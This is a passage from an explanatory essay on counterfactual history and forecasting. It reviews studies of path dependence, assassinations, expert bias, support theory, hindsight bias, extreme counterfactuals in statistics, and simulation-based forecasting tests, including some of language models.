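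So a huge shock to the size of cities faded within a generation. This is good evidence that something about their locations, or about the habits and property of the people who came back, helped return them towards their former size. But the method compares cities with one another, so it can't detect anything that affected all of them alike. The war also brought Japan an occupation and a new constitution, which could have changed every city without affecting the coefficient. A city could also have regained its former size with different people living in it.

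In *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012), Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin found an effect that did last. Rivers in the south-eastern United States drop over rapids at the "fall line", the last such obstacle before the sea. Boats had to stop there while people hauled the goods overland (portage), and some of the falls also powered early mills. Trading towns such as Richmond, Virginia, and Augusta, Georgia, grew up at these points. Canals, railways and other sources of power made the original advantages obsolete long ago.

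Bleakley and Lin compared the places where rivers cross the fall line with other places along the same rivers and along the same line. This helps separate the effect of portage from the general benefits of living near a river or in that part of the country. They found that population was still concentrated at the old portage sites in 2000. Cities also tended to be larger where the river drained a larger area upstream, as we would expect if they had grown by handling that area's trade.

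The result shows that a cause can keep having effects after it has disappeared. People and firms move to a town because others are already there, so an early lead can sustain itself. But rapids that stopped every boat for a century or more were a substantial reason to build a town, so the result does not show that a trivial event, such as the fine morning that persuaded Maruyama's settler, can have the same effect.

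The American and Japanese findings are both compatible with a system that has several possible stable outcomes, even though they seem to conflict. A modest advantage can decide where people settle before any town exists, but once there is a large city, even the destruction of half its buildings may not move it, because its former residents have reasons to return and rebuild. A historian judging whether a change would have faded therefore has to consider its timing as well as its size. The fire that burned much of Richmond in 1865 did not move the city, but an accident that kept the first traders away from the falls of the James River could have permanently changed its location.

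For politics, the closest thing to an experiment is *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009), which compares successful and failed assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Its main comparison covers 251 attempts in which the attacker used a weapon, 59 of which killed the leader. Once a shot has been fired or a bomb has gone off, survival is often a matter of luck. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded there. Comparing countries with and without assassination attempts would be misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways.

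When the leader was an autocrat, a successful assassination attempt made the country 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than a failed one did, and on average the change lasted. Successful attempts also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts. This comparison is better evidence that chance events can have large political effects than any single story is, because it doesn't depend on a historian's account of what would have happened in a particular country.

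If 100 autocrats who would have narrowly survived died instead, we should expect about thirteen more of their countries to move towards democracy in the next year, but we can't tell from the study which thirteen. The study also compares deaths with narrow escapes, which have effects of their own, since a frightened ruler may become more repressive. The evidence is even less direct for Sarajevo. Franz Ferdinand was an heir, not a ruler, so his death did not replace the person making Austria-Hungary's decisions. It mattered because of how the people already in power reacted.

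## Do beliefs and added detail sway what experts find plausible?

Lebow and Schroeder both know the history of July 1914 well, but they disagree about whether war could have been avoided, partly because they have different theories of what causes wars. Tetlock wanted to know how far such theories affect what experts find plausible, so he ran a series of studies on people who analyse world politics for a living. Many of his questions were about close-call counterfactuals, claims that history nearly took a different path.

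### Almost wrong and almost right

Tetlock reported two of these studies in a 1998 article subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right". In the first, experts judged close calls that would count against particular theories of the past. For example, if one country had come close to dominating Europe, that would suggest states balance against rising powers less reliably than neorealists believe. Experts who held a theory were more sceptical than others of the close calls that counted against it.

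An expert could resist a close call by denying that the antecedent could have happened, by denying that the consequent would have followed, or by accepting both and arguing that history would have turned out much the same in the long run. Experts committed to a theory used all three defences more than their colleagues did, most often arguing that the long-run difference would have been small and least often attacking the antecedent. For instance, a neorealist could grant that Germany might have taken Paris in 1914 but add that the other powers would soon have united against it. This third defence, called a redirecting counterfactual, is the hardest to check because it concerns events furthest from the point of divergence.

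The pattern doesn't prove that the experts were biased. Someone with good evidence for balancing should doubt a story in which balancing fails. Some experts may also have adopted the theory because they had already studied the close calls and found them unconvincing.

Tetlock's stronger evidence came from a questionnaire that measured the experts' need for closure, meaning a preference for definite answers over open questions, and their preference for simple explanations. Experts who scored high were especially likely to reject the threatening close calls. A preference for simplicity has no bearing on whether Germany could have won, so it should not affect the answer. One possible innocent explanation is that people who like closure hold their theories more firmly than a short questionnaire can detect, but that would leave open why they were so sure.

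In the second study, Tetlock returned to experts who had made forecasts on topics such as the future of the Soviet Union. Those whose forecasts had failed tended to believe that the outcome they predicted had nearly happened, and again the tendency was strongest among those who preferred closure and simplicity. The same style of thinking was therefore associated with rejecting close calls about the past and accepting them about one's own forecasts.

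These two attitudes are compatible in principle. The balance of power could be robust even though the Soviet Union fell by a narrow margin. Someone who gave an outcome a 70 per cent chance can also reasonably think afterwards that it nearly happened, since she had reasons for that estimate. But if her theory made the outcome likely and it did not occur, she should trust the theory somewhat less, even if the outcome nearly happened.

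In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book based on twenty years of experts' forecasts, Tetlock measured how much the experts changed their minds. He placed them on a scale from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, to "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. For each forecast, he used Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to calculate how much the expert should have revised their confidence. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs whose forecasts failed made only 19 per cent of the required revision, while foxes made 59 per cent. If an expert was 80 per cent confident in a theory and should have dropped to 40 per cent, a typical hedgehog would drop to about 72 per cent and a typical fox to about 56.

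When their forecasts succeeded, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by 80 per cent of the required amount and foxes by 60 per cent. Foxes changed their beliefs too little, by about the same proportion whether they had been right or wrong. Hedgehogs learned much more from being right than from being wrong. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that in some exercises hedgehogs who had been wrong became more confident when they should have become less so.

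These figures are better evidence of error than the 1998 results, because they come from the experts' own stated probabilities. Each expert had estimated beforehand how likely the outcome was if her theory was right and if a rival theory was right. An expert who then doesn't change her confidence in her theory is contradicting her own estimates. Her only defense would be to show that those estimates were careless, which would also be a fault.

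LeCompte also reports that hedgehogs were more likely than foxes to see the distant past as determined but the recent past, which they had tried to forecast, as highly contingent. Hedgehogs invoked near misses to defend their own forecasts but did not always let rivals do the same. Both groups had double standards for evidence. Foxes admitted this reluctantly, while hedgehogs argued that established knowledge deserves extra protection. The hedgehogs have a point, but LeCompte notes that they were also less responsive than foxes to the quality of unwelcome evidence.

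### When did peace become inevitable?

The first study in Tetlock and Lebow's 2001 article, *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, supported the 1998 finding. Experts with a high need for closure relied more on covering laws, which are generalisations that are supposed to explain particular events, such as the claim that nuclear deterrence prevents wars between nuclear powers. These experts were also quicker to dismiss close calls that cast doubt on such laws.

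In the second study, experts judged when some kind of peaceful ending to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and how likely it had been on earlier days. They also judged when every more violent ending had become impossible, and how likely those endings had been before that. The crisis had to end either peacefully or more violently, so the two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent on every day, and a peaceful ending should become inevitable at the same moment that a more violent one becomes impossible.

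When the experts judged violent endings as a single group, their probabilities for peace and violence added up to slightly more than 100 per cent. Other judgments involved unpacking, or breaking a general possibility into specific scenarios. The experts divided violent endings into six kinds, based on factors such as whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The six probabilities added up to far more than the experts gave to violence in general, and adding the probability of peace brought the totals well above 100 per cent.

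For example, someone might say that on a particular day there was a 70 per cent chance of peace and a 35 per cent chance of violence, which add up to 105 per cent. If she then gives each of the six violent endings a 10 per cent chance, the chance of violence rises to 60 per cent and the total to 130 per cent.

The third study covered centuries rather than days. It asked experts when Western domination of the world had become inevitable and when the alternatives to it had become impossible. Again, dividing the alternatives into specific kinds made them seem more likely in total. This time the most affected experts were those least attached to closure and simplicity, who had been better at taking close calls seriously but also inflated the probabilities of those close calls more.

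Part of the effect might come from how people fill in forms. An expert who thinks each of six violent endings had a 1 per cent chance may write 5 per cent for each, because 1 per cent looks like a dismissal. Her answers then add up to 30 per cent, which exaggerates her real estimate of 6. But a historian who publishes six separate "small but real" possibilities would mislead readers in the same way.

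### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had explained the effect of unpacking in 1994 with what they called support theory. According to the theory, people judge the probability of a description of an event, not of the event itself. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when someone reads it. If exactly one of two hypotheses A and B is true, the judged probability of A is:

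P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B. The important assumption is that a general description usually has less support than a list of its parts. People who read "war" think of some routes to war, but a list brings more routes to mind and makes each one more prominent.

Suppose an expert, asked about the missile crisis, finds 6 units of support for peace, 3 for a war confined to the Caribbean and 3 for a wider war. If she considers all three together, she gives them probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, which add up to 100 per cent, as they should. Now suppose she considers them one at a time.

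| Question | Support for it | Support for "anything else" | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace? | 6 | 4, although the parts would have 6 | 60% |
| War confined to the Caribbean? | 3 | 6, although the parts would have 9 | 33% |
| Wider war? | 3 | 6, although the parts would have 9 | 33% |

Her estimates add up to about 127 per cent. If we ask her only about peace and war in general, she says 60 and 40, which add up to 100. This fits Tetlock and Lebow's finding that the experts' totals were close to 100 per cent until the experts split the violent endings into more specific ones.

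Tversky and Koehler demonstrated the effect by asking Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. On average, the students attributed 58 per cent of deaths to natural causes. But their estimates for heart disease (22 per cent), cancer (18 per cent) and other natural causes (33 per cent) added up to 73 per cent. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32 per cent, while the estimates for specific causes added up to 53 per cent.

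We know that more than 90 per cent of American deaths are from natural causes, so unpacking made the students' estimates more accurate for natural deaths and less accurate for unnatural ones. When probabilities add up to too much, at least one of them must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the total. The experts on Cuba may have overestimated the danger of war after listing the forms it could take, or underestimated it before.

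### A more detailed story that seems more likely

People often confuse this with the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than a less detailed version of it. In 1982, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested it on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The typical estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for both events.

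An invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future with both events includes the suspension. Adding the invasion makes the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the suspension, but it also excludes every other way the suspension could have come about. Each analyst saw only one version, so the contradiction is between two similar groups rather than within any one analyst's judgments.

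An expert can overestimate the parts of an event without committing the conjunction fallacy. Suppose she gives war in October 1962 a 20 per cent chance, then gives 10 per cent each to war through an air strike, through a clash at sea and through an accident. If these routes exclude one another, they add up to 30 per cent, more than she gave war itself. She has not committed the conjunction fallacy, because she rated no single route likelier than war. She would have committed it if she had given war through a clash at sea 25 per cent.

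The two mistakes need different remedies. Readers of a long, vivid account of Mozart living to sixty-five should remember that every added detail makes the account less probable. Readers of a list of ways the missile crisis could have led to war should check that the probabilities they give to those ways and to peace add up to 100 per cent. The list may still be useful, because it can remind them of a real possibility they might have forgotten, such as war through an accident.

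### What imagining alternatives does to hindsight

Lebow recommends counterfactuals partly to reduce hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three components: people misremember what they predicted, come to think the event was objectively more likely, and overrate their own ability to predict. A historian who never made a forecast about 1914 has none to misremember, but she can easily think the war was more likely than it was.

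*Hindsight bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this. Five groups of students read the same account of an obscure 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely they would have thought each of four outcomes. One group was not told how the conflict ended. Each of the other four was told that a different outcome had occurred. The table gives the average estimates.

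| Outcome | Students not told the outcome | Students told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The last column adds up to 170 per cent. All the students had the same background evidence, so the four groups who were told an outcome can't all have been right about how predictable it was. Three of the four outcomes were untrue, yet students still found reasons in the account to expect each one.

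Thinking about alternatives can weaken hindsight bias. In *Expert Political Judgment*, experts remembered their earlier forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes. LeCompte reports that when experts went through scenarios based on the conditions that had held at the time, their recollections moved part of the way back to their original forecasts. This is good evidence that their recall improved, because Tetlock had the original forecasts on file and could compare the recollections with them.

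But a counterfactual can also make an event seem *more* inevitable if it gives a satisfying explanation of that event, as Roese (2004) points out. "If the driver had not taken the wrong turn, there would have been no war" makes the war depend on an accident, but can also leave readers feeling that once the car had turned, everything else had to follow. Struggling to think of alternatives can have the same effect. The psychologists Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people for either two or ten ways the British–Gurkha conflict could have ended differently. Those asked for ten thought the actual outcome more inevitable, apparently because they found the task hard and took this as a sign that there were few alternatives.

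According to Roese, the treatment works best when people engage vividly with several causal paths to other outcomes. But this engagement also makes people's probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent.

### Too much imagination

Tetlock studied that drawback in experts' forecasts. Scenario consultants tell businesses that imagining a wider range of futures can reduce overconfidence. Tetlock had his experts try such exercises on the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the results for Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent. After it, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent.

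Tetlock explained that experts began with the abstract idea of Canada's disintegration and moved on to specific stories. In one, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. Each story is plausible, and thinking about it makes the other possibilities hard to keep in mind. Foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the most affected. Hedgehogs dismissed many of the stories out of hand, which protected them in this case. LeCompte adds that scenarios of change inflated probabilities more than scenarios in which things stayed the same, and that more detail inflated them further.

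Probabilities that total 158 per cent are incoherent whatever happens in Canada. Caplan says the exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. LeCompte calls this evidence limited, and caution seems right because the experts, however many took part, were forecasting the fate of only two countries. If Quebec had seceded, an exercise that made people take secession more seriously would have seemed to improve their forecasts.

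A better reason to think the exercise made forecasts worse is that experts across Tetlock's whole study overestimated the probability of change and underestimated that of the status quo, even without scenarios. An exercise that makes change seem more likely therefore adds to this error.

Hindsight bias usually makes people underrate the alternatives to what happened, so imagining those alternatives may correct it. This could be why scenarios helped experts remember their old forecasts more accurately but seem to have made new forecasts worse. Imagining alternatives can also overcorrect. LeCompte reports that when experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100 per cent, with the foxes worst affected. Tetlock had no true odds of war in 1962 to compare with their answers, so we know that those experts were inconsistent but not how far their answers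 were from the truth.

When experts discovered that their probabilities were inconsistent, hedgehogs tended to go back to the ones they had given before the exercise, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during it. Both responses make the probabilities add up to 100 per cent again, but this does not show that the new probabilities are right.

People can learn to use scenarios more carefully. In a later forecasting tournament involving Tetlock, some forecasters were trained in scenario development and others in probabilistic reasoning. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, says that the scenario training covered drivers of change and best and worst cases, but also taught people to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100 per cent. The training took less than an hour a year. Collins calls it a rare exception, since teaching people about their biases usually does little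 for their decisions. In the tournament's published results, the training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent over four years. So the harm in the Canadian exercise may have come less from imagining futures than from not checking that their probabilities added up to 100 per cent.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the computer scientist Daniel Paleka and colleagues asked language models for the probabilities of logically connected events, such as an event and its opposite. The models that gave more consistent answers also tended to forecast more accurately. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, at least where the questions are about the future and the answers eventually become known. But a forecaster can easily be consistent without knowing anything. If she gives every event a 50 per cent chance, for example, her probabilities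 for an event and its opposite will always add up to 100 per cent.

### Do the findings undermine the criteria?

In 2010, the political scientist Ian Lustick considered what these findings meant for the project Tetlock had begun with Belkin. He saw Tetlock move from optimism to pessimism across five works spanning about a decade. Tetlock had first hoped that good rules for counterfactuals would make social science more rigorous, but his own experiments persuaded him that experts were poor at following such rules. In Lustick's summary, history is hard to learn from because it happens only once, and people's biases keep them from learning what they could.

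A standard can be sound even if people often fail to meet it, so the experiments do not show that analysts should ignore cotenability or state their antecedents vaguely. They do show that some of the criteria protect less than they seem to. The 1998 experts, for example, would have applied the theoretical criterion by consulting the theories they already held. A neorealist who rejects a close call because it conflicts with balancing is following the rule as he understands it.

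The 1996 criteria also don't require an analyst to add up the probabilities of rival stories, so each of the stories about Canada could have passed them. Levy's rule about rival counterfactuals comes closest, and it would work better if it also required analysts to give probabilities that total 100 per cent. Lebow warned against the conjunction fallacy in 2000, but that warning doesn't cover unpacking.

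Lustick's own solution was to generate counterfactuals by computer simulation. A researcher writes rules for how leaders, parties or states behave, then runs the program thousands of times with small variations, each run producing an artificial history. Researchers can then learn from many possible histories instead of only the one that happened, without relying on anyone's memory or sense of what is vivid. Lustick thought Tetlock had been wrong to dismiss the approach as promising in theory but impractical.

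Simulation solves the problem of incoherence. If 300 of 1,000 runs end in war, the other 700 do not, and dividing the wars into six kinds leaves the total at 300. It doesn't solve the problem of belief in the same way, because someone has to choose the rules. A neorealist and a critic of neorealism could each write a program that confirms what they expected. Unlike a colleague's intuition, though, the rules are visible in the code, so a critic can change one and see whether the result holds.

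Tetlock now seems to accept at least part of this view, since he and Lustick published a joint paper in favour of simulation in 2021. One commentary on it states its objection in its title, *Agent‐based models with qualitative data are thought experiments, not policy engines*. If that is right, the programs are an elaborate form of counterfactual reasoning and need standards of their own. Another commentary, *Reaction*, broadly agrees with Lustick and Tetlock that such issues are too complex for people to simulate in their heads. It recommends running many models with different assumptions instead of relying on one. If war follows in 20 per cent of runs under one theory and 70 per cent under another, the researcher knows how much depends on the choice of theory, and it is more honest to report that range than either figure alone.

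Although Caplan found Tetlock's results on scenarios striking, he doesn't think they discredit counterfactual history as a whole. In *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, he argues that some short-range claims are still well supported, such as the claim that if Lenin had died in early 1917, his followers would not have violently overthrown Kerensky's government. Caplan says the evidence for this is strong and specific, and that in decades of studying the period he has never heard of another party that seriously considered such a coup. He concludes that the Russian Civil War would probably not have happened, though he accepts that other disasters might have ruined Russia later.

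The first claim is much safer than the second. It depends on what the Bolsheviks would have done without Lenin, and historians can study the arguments he had with them that year. The second claim requires that nobody else would have started a civil war, but parties like Lenin's were not the only threat. In the late summer of 1917 General Lavr Kornilov sent troops towards the capital, and Kerensky treated this as an attempt to seize power. Unpacking is useful here because "civil war" may bring only the Bolsheviks to mind until someone lists the generals as well.

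## Can a claim about what never happened be tested?

Nobody can observe a Russia in which Lenin died early in 1917, so Caplan's claim about Lenin can't be checked directly. Projectability, the last of Tetlock and Belkin's 1996 criteria, offers an indirect test, because Caplan's connecting principles also have consequences in the actual world.

One example is the claim that the dinosaurs would have survived if an asteroid had not struck the Earth 66 million years ago. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay in Italy, dating from the extinction, contained about thirty times the background level of iridium. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but much more plentiful in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth. Testing this hypothesis required other evidence, because the Italian clay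 had suggested it in the first place. An impact that large should have left other traces.

| What the hypothesis predicted | What geologists found |
|---|---|
| Extra iridium in rocks of the same age elsewhere | About 160 times the background level in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand, then similar layers at many other sites |
| Mineral grains deformed by sudden, extreme pressure | Quartz grains of this kind in the same layer |
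| A very large crater of the right age | A buried crater about 180 kilometres wide at Chicxulub in Mexico, which geologists linked to the extinction in 1991 |
| Sudden losses among other forms of life | The abrupt disappearance of much of the ocean's plankton |

These findings are excellent evidence that an asteroid struck and did enormous damage. But the counterfactual also requires that nothing else would have killed the dinosaurs soon afterwards, and there were huge volcanic eruptions in India at around the same time. Someone who thinks the eruptions alone would have killed the dinosaurs can accept everything in the table. To answer them, we need to know other things, such as whether dinosaurs were already declining before the impact.

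We can also test the general principle on other impacts. An asteroid that left a crater about 100 kilometres wide in Siberia some 36 million years ago caused no comparable extinction. So not every large impact wipes out much of life, and anyone who relies on the principle has to explain what made Chicxulub worse.

Historians seldom have evidence this good. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, Virmajoki points out that a generalisation yields predictions only with the help of further assumptions. For example, we can use the principle that dictators yield to firm threats to predict what a dictator will do only if we assume that he heard the threat and believed it. If he fights anyway, a defender of the principle can always reply that he didn't hear the threat or didn't believe it. Virmajoki adds that historical processes are slow and that we often can't wait for the results before deciding what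 to do.

These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but the test is still useful. If a defender of the principle says that the dictator thought the threat was a bluff, we can look for signs of that in his papers. If she needs a new excuse for every dictator who fought, we should stop using the principle to decide what Hitler would have done in 1938.

### Predicting what the archives will show

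New evidence about Khrushchev that emerged in the Gorbachev years counted against the claim that a firmer Kennedy would have kept Soviet missiles out of Cuba. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) want historians to set up such tests deliberately, by predicting what unseen evidence about the past will show. They call this retrodiction. One historian, for example, had concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States stopped being an issue in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt grew close. This was in effect a prediction about later documents, but archives on both sides of the Atlantic showed that the debts caused friction for decades.

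Historians could publish such predictions, with their degree of confidence, before visiting an archive. Gill and colleagues also propose tournaments in which contestants predict the contents of newly released documents held by the organisers. Nobody yet knows whether foxes are better than hedgehogs at predicting the past, but we could find out with enough questions.

Gill and colleagues distinguish retrodiction from counterfactual reasoning because retrodiction concerns things that really happened. It can still test the principles behind a counterfactual. Harvey, for instance, could predict what Gore's likely advisers wrote about Iraq in their private papers in 2001 and 2002. If his account is right, the papers should show that they wanted inspectors back and accepted that this might mean war. Papers in which they ruled out an invasion would badly damage his argument. Supporting evidence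 would help him less, since Bush's campaign against Iraq could have influenced what the advisers wrote.

### Counterfactuals far from the data

A connecting principle can also come from a statistical model of many cases. But a model will produce an answer for any values a researcher enters, no matter how different they are from the real cases. *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (King and Zeng, 2007) gives the example of a model in which one more year of education raises a person's income by $1,000, which implies that fifty more years would raise it by $50,000.

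A good fit to the data is no protection. Suppose, as a toy example, that all our cases have values of *x* between 1 and 2, and two formulas fit them about equally well.

| *x* | Prediction from 3*x* − 2 | Prediction from *x*² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 13 | 25 |
| 10 | 28 | 100 |

Between 1 and 2, the two formulas give almost the same answer. At 10, one answer is more than three times the other, and we can't tell from the data which is right. King and Zeng proved a general version of this in a more technical article, *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*. If two models give similar answers near the centre of the data and neither has unlimited slopes, then the maximum difference between their answers about a counterfactual grows in proportion to its distance from that centre. This is only an upper limit, so two models may still give similar answers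 far from the centre.

King and Zeng use a shape called the convex hull to judge whether a counterfactual is too far from the real cases. With two variables, we can picture each real case as a nail in a cork board, and the convex hull as the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the nails. A model's estimate for a counterfactual inside the hull fills a gap between real cases, while an estimate for one outside it extends a trend beyond anything observed. The same idea works with more variables.

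A counterfactual lies inside the hull if some weighted average of real cases would match it. An autocratic Canada is inside only if a weighted average of real autocracies would match Canada's trade, infant mortality and other measured features. King and Zeng found that no such average matches Canada in 1996, but that an autocratic Poland in 1990, just after the country had become a democracy, was inside.

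They then switched every full democracy in a large data set to an autocracy, and every autocracy to a full democracy. This gave 5,814 counterfactuals, each about one country in one year, and only 28.4 per cent were inside the hull. The share was 53.6 per cent for democracies turned into autocracies and 17.6 per cent for autocracies turned into democracies. For autocracies in Europe and the former Soviet Union it was 23.3 per cent, which is a reason to doubt that statistics can show how a democratic Soviet Union would have behaved.

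King and Zeng also re-examined a study of civil wars since 1945 by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis. The study had found that the odds of successful peacebuilding were 23 times higher when the United Nations ran an operation with extensive civilian tasks, such as overseeing elections. When King and Zeng reversed the UN's decision in each war, none of the counterfactuals was inside the hull. This is not very surprising, because only seven wars had such an operation and the model contained ten other variables. Seven cases can't enclose any space in ten dimensions, just as two nails can't enclose any area on a cork board.

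King and Zeng then added one term to the model, so that the effect of an operation could depend on how long the war had lasted. The old and new models gave nearly the same predictions for all but six of the 122 actual wars, but their predictions for the imagined wars differed widely. Where the original model gave a 50 per cent chance of success, the new one gave chances ranging from almost zero to nearly 100 per cent. For very short wars, the new model estimated that an operation multiplied the odds of success by about 1.3 instead of 23. King and Zeng don't claim that their version is right, only that the evidence isn't enough to tell which model is better.

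The political scientist James Morrow replied that theory can guide us where data cannot. In *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*, King and Zeng agree, as long as researchers don't present conclusions from theory as if they came from evidence. In a later exchange, Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides proposed other measures, which assume more about how the data arose. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) concede that their test may be too cautious if those assumptions are correct, but say that researchers usually can't be sure of them.

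The test can also be too lenient, because it considers only the variables in the data set. Leaving out a variable can never move a counterfactual from inside the hull to outside, so a researcher who measures less about each country will find more of her counterfactuals acceptable. For a question such as whether Gore would have invaded Iraq, there is no large set of similar cases to draw a hull around.

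### What do the experts' own beliefs imply?

Tetlock has tried another approach for cases like that. American experts often blame particular decisions for the decline in US-China relations. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) asked how much those decisions should matter according to the experts' own views.

They interviewed fifteen experts, read the work of many more, and sorted American opinion into four schools by how aggressive and how powerful each thinks China is. They estimated the probability each school would give to five possible futures, such as China lashing out militarily within ten years. Then they considered four changes to the past. In one, the United States had pressed Taiwan more consistently to prepare its defences. In another, it had never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. For each change, they estimated how each school's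 view of China today would differ, and used the rules of probability to calculate the school's new forecasts.

The forecasts changed little when the history was altered. The school most worried about China put the chance that China would lash out at 39 per cent, and at 32 per cent if Taiwan had prepared harder. Without the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan fell by only 3 points. Scoblic and colleagues suggest that many supposed turning points may not have been turning points.

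Some of this stability may come from the method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school is 80 per cent sure China is aggressive, and puts the chance of an attack at 45 per cent if it is and 15 per cent if it isn't. Its overall forecast is then 39 per cent. If a different past lowered the 80 to 70, the forecast would fall only to 36. Forecasts will tend to change little whenever the past can affect them only through today's opinion of China. The method seems to leave little room for other effects, such as the possibility that a well-defended Taiwan might deter a China that was just as aggressive and powerful as before.

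The probabilities were also the researchers' own estimates of what each school believes, and they accept that they may have misread some of those beliefs. They call their measure a "silver" standard because it shows what analysts' beliefs imply, not what would have happened. All four schools could be wrong about China. The exercise can still catch inconsistencies. An analyst who calls Taiwan's weak defences a historic mistake, but whose forecast hardly changes without that mistake, has to revise one opinion or the other.

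### Worlds that can be rerun

Dominant powers regularly emerged in Cederman's simulated systems of states. This is good evidence about what the rules in his program imply, and so about the logic of the theory behind them. But we would need historical evidence that real rulers followed similar rules before we could use the simulations to judge how close any real state came to dominating Europe.

A simulation can also test the people who make counterfactual claims. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, started its programme *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* because hardly anyone had measured whether such claims were accurate. Hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations, where the organisers could find out the right answers. IARPA says the programme helped analysts work out how history would have differed if someone had acted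 differently on a given date, though its summary gives no figures for accuracy. Scoblic and colleagues report that research on counterfactuals in simulated worlds supports an earlier finding that the best forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time.

Reruns also make the scoring fairer. If war breaks out in 50 of 200 runs of an altered world, a forecaster who gave it a 30 per cent chance was nearly right, even if the first run ended in peace. Real history can't be rerun, so nobody can check an answer to Hájek's question of how likely the consequent was, given the antecedent.

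Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tested language models in this way in *ForecastBench-Sim*, using the strategy game Freeciv. Each model read a report on a game at turn 60 and predicted what would happen later. In two small trials, the researchers copied the saved game and either gave one civilisation 500 gold or changed its government to a republic. They then played the altered game forward and scored forecasts about it.

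Lee and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. All nine models had a positive average "intervention gain" in both trials, though it never exceeded 0.062. To check whether the wording alone explained the results, they gave one model, Opus 4.5, questions with a condition that changed nothing, and its score barely changed, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real change of government, its score rose to 0.360, worse than answering 50 per cent every time. The model was clearly reacting to the change itself, but this score is no evidence that it reacted well, though newer models may do better.

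Lee and colleagues warn that skill at Freeciv may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents, because the game has fixed rules and its computer players follow set routines. History poses a further difficulty because Harvey and Lebow disagree about what its rules are, whereas someone forecasting a game can learn from the rules what a republic does.

There is some evidence that part of the skill carries over. Across 30 language models, scores on yes-or-no questions about Freeciv correlated at 0.43 with scores on a real-world forecasting benchmark. But the Freeciv questions tested forecasting rather than counterfactual judgment. A more direct check would give the same people counterfactual questions about a simulated world and retrodiction questions about unopened files. If those who did well at one also did well at the other, we would have more reason to trust their judgment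 about a Gore presidency.

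## What takes the place of the actual past in a scenario about the future of AI?

The minimal-rewrite rule works because historians largely agree about what happened. Lebow and Schroeder agree on which way the archduke's driver turned, even though they disagree about whether peace could have lasted beyond 1914. Someone writing a scenario about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2030 has no such record to alter. If she imagines that governments agree in 2027 to stop companies from training more powerful systems, she can't say how much difference the agreement makes until she decides what would have happened without it.

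A historian compares an imagined course of events with the actual one, but a scenario writer has to compare two imagined courses, using one as the baseline from which the other departs. A mistake about either distorts the comparison. Historians occasionally construct baselines too. Winter, for example, projected pre-war death rates through 1914–18, but he could rely on a slow and steady trend, whereas people disagree about the rate of change in AI.

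### Scenarios instead of forecasts

Steven Weber took up the problem in "Counterfactuals, Past and Future", a chapter in Tetlock and Belkin's 1996 volume. He valued historical counterfactuals for changing how people think, and thought stories about the future could do the same. In "God Gave Physics the Easy Problems" (2000), Weber, Lebow, Steven Bernstein and Janice Gross Stein developed this idea into a method. They argued that world politics is more like biological evolution than planetary motion, because chance and learning keep changing its course. Scholars can often explain what happened, but should not expect to predict particular outcomes.

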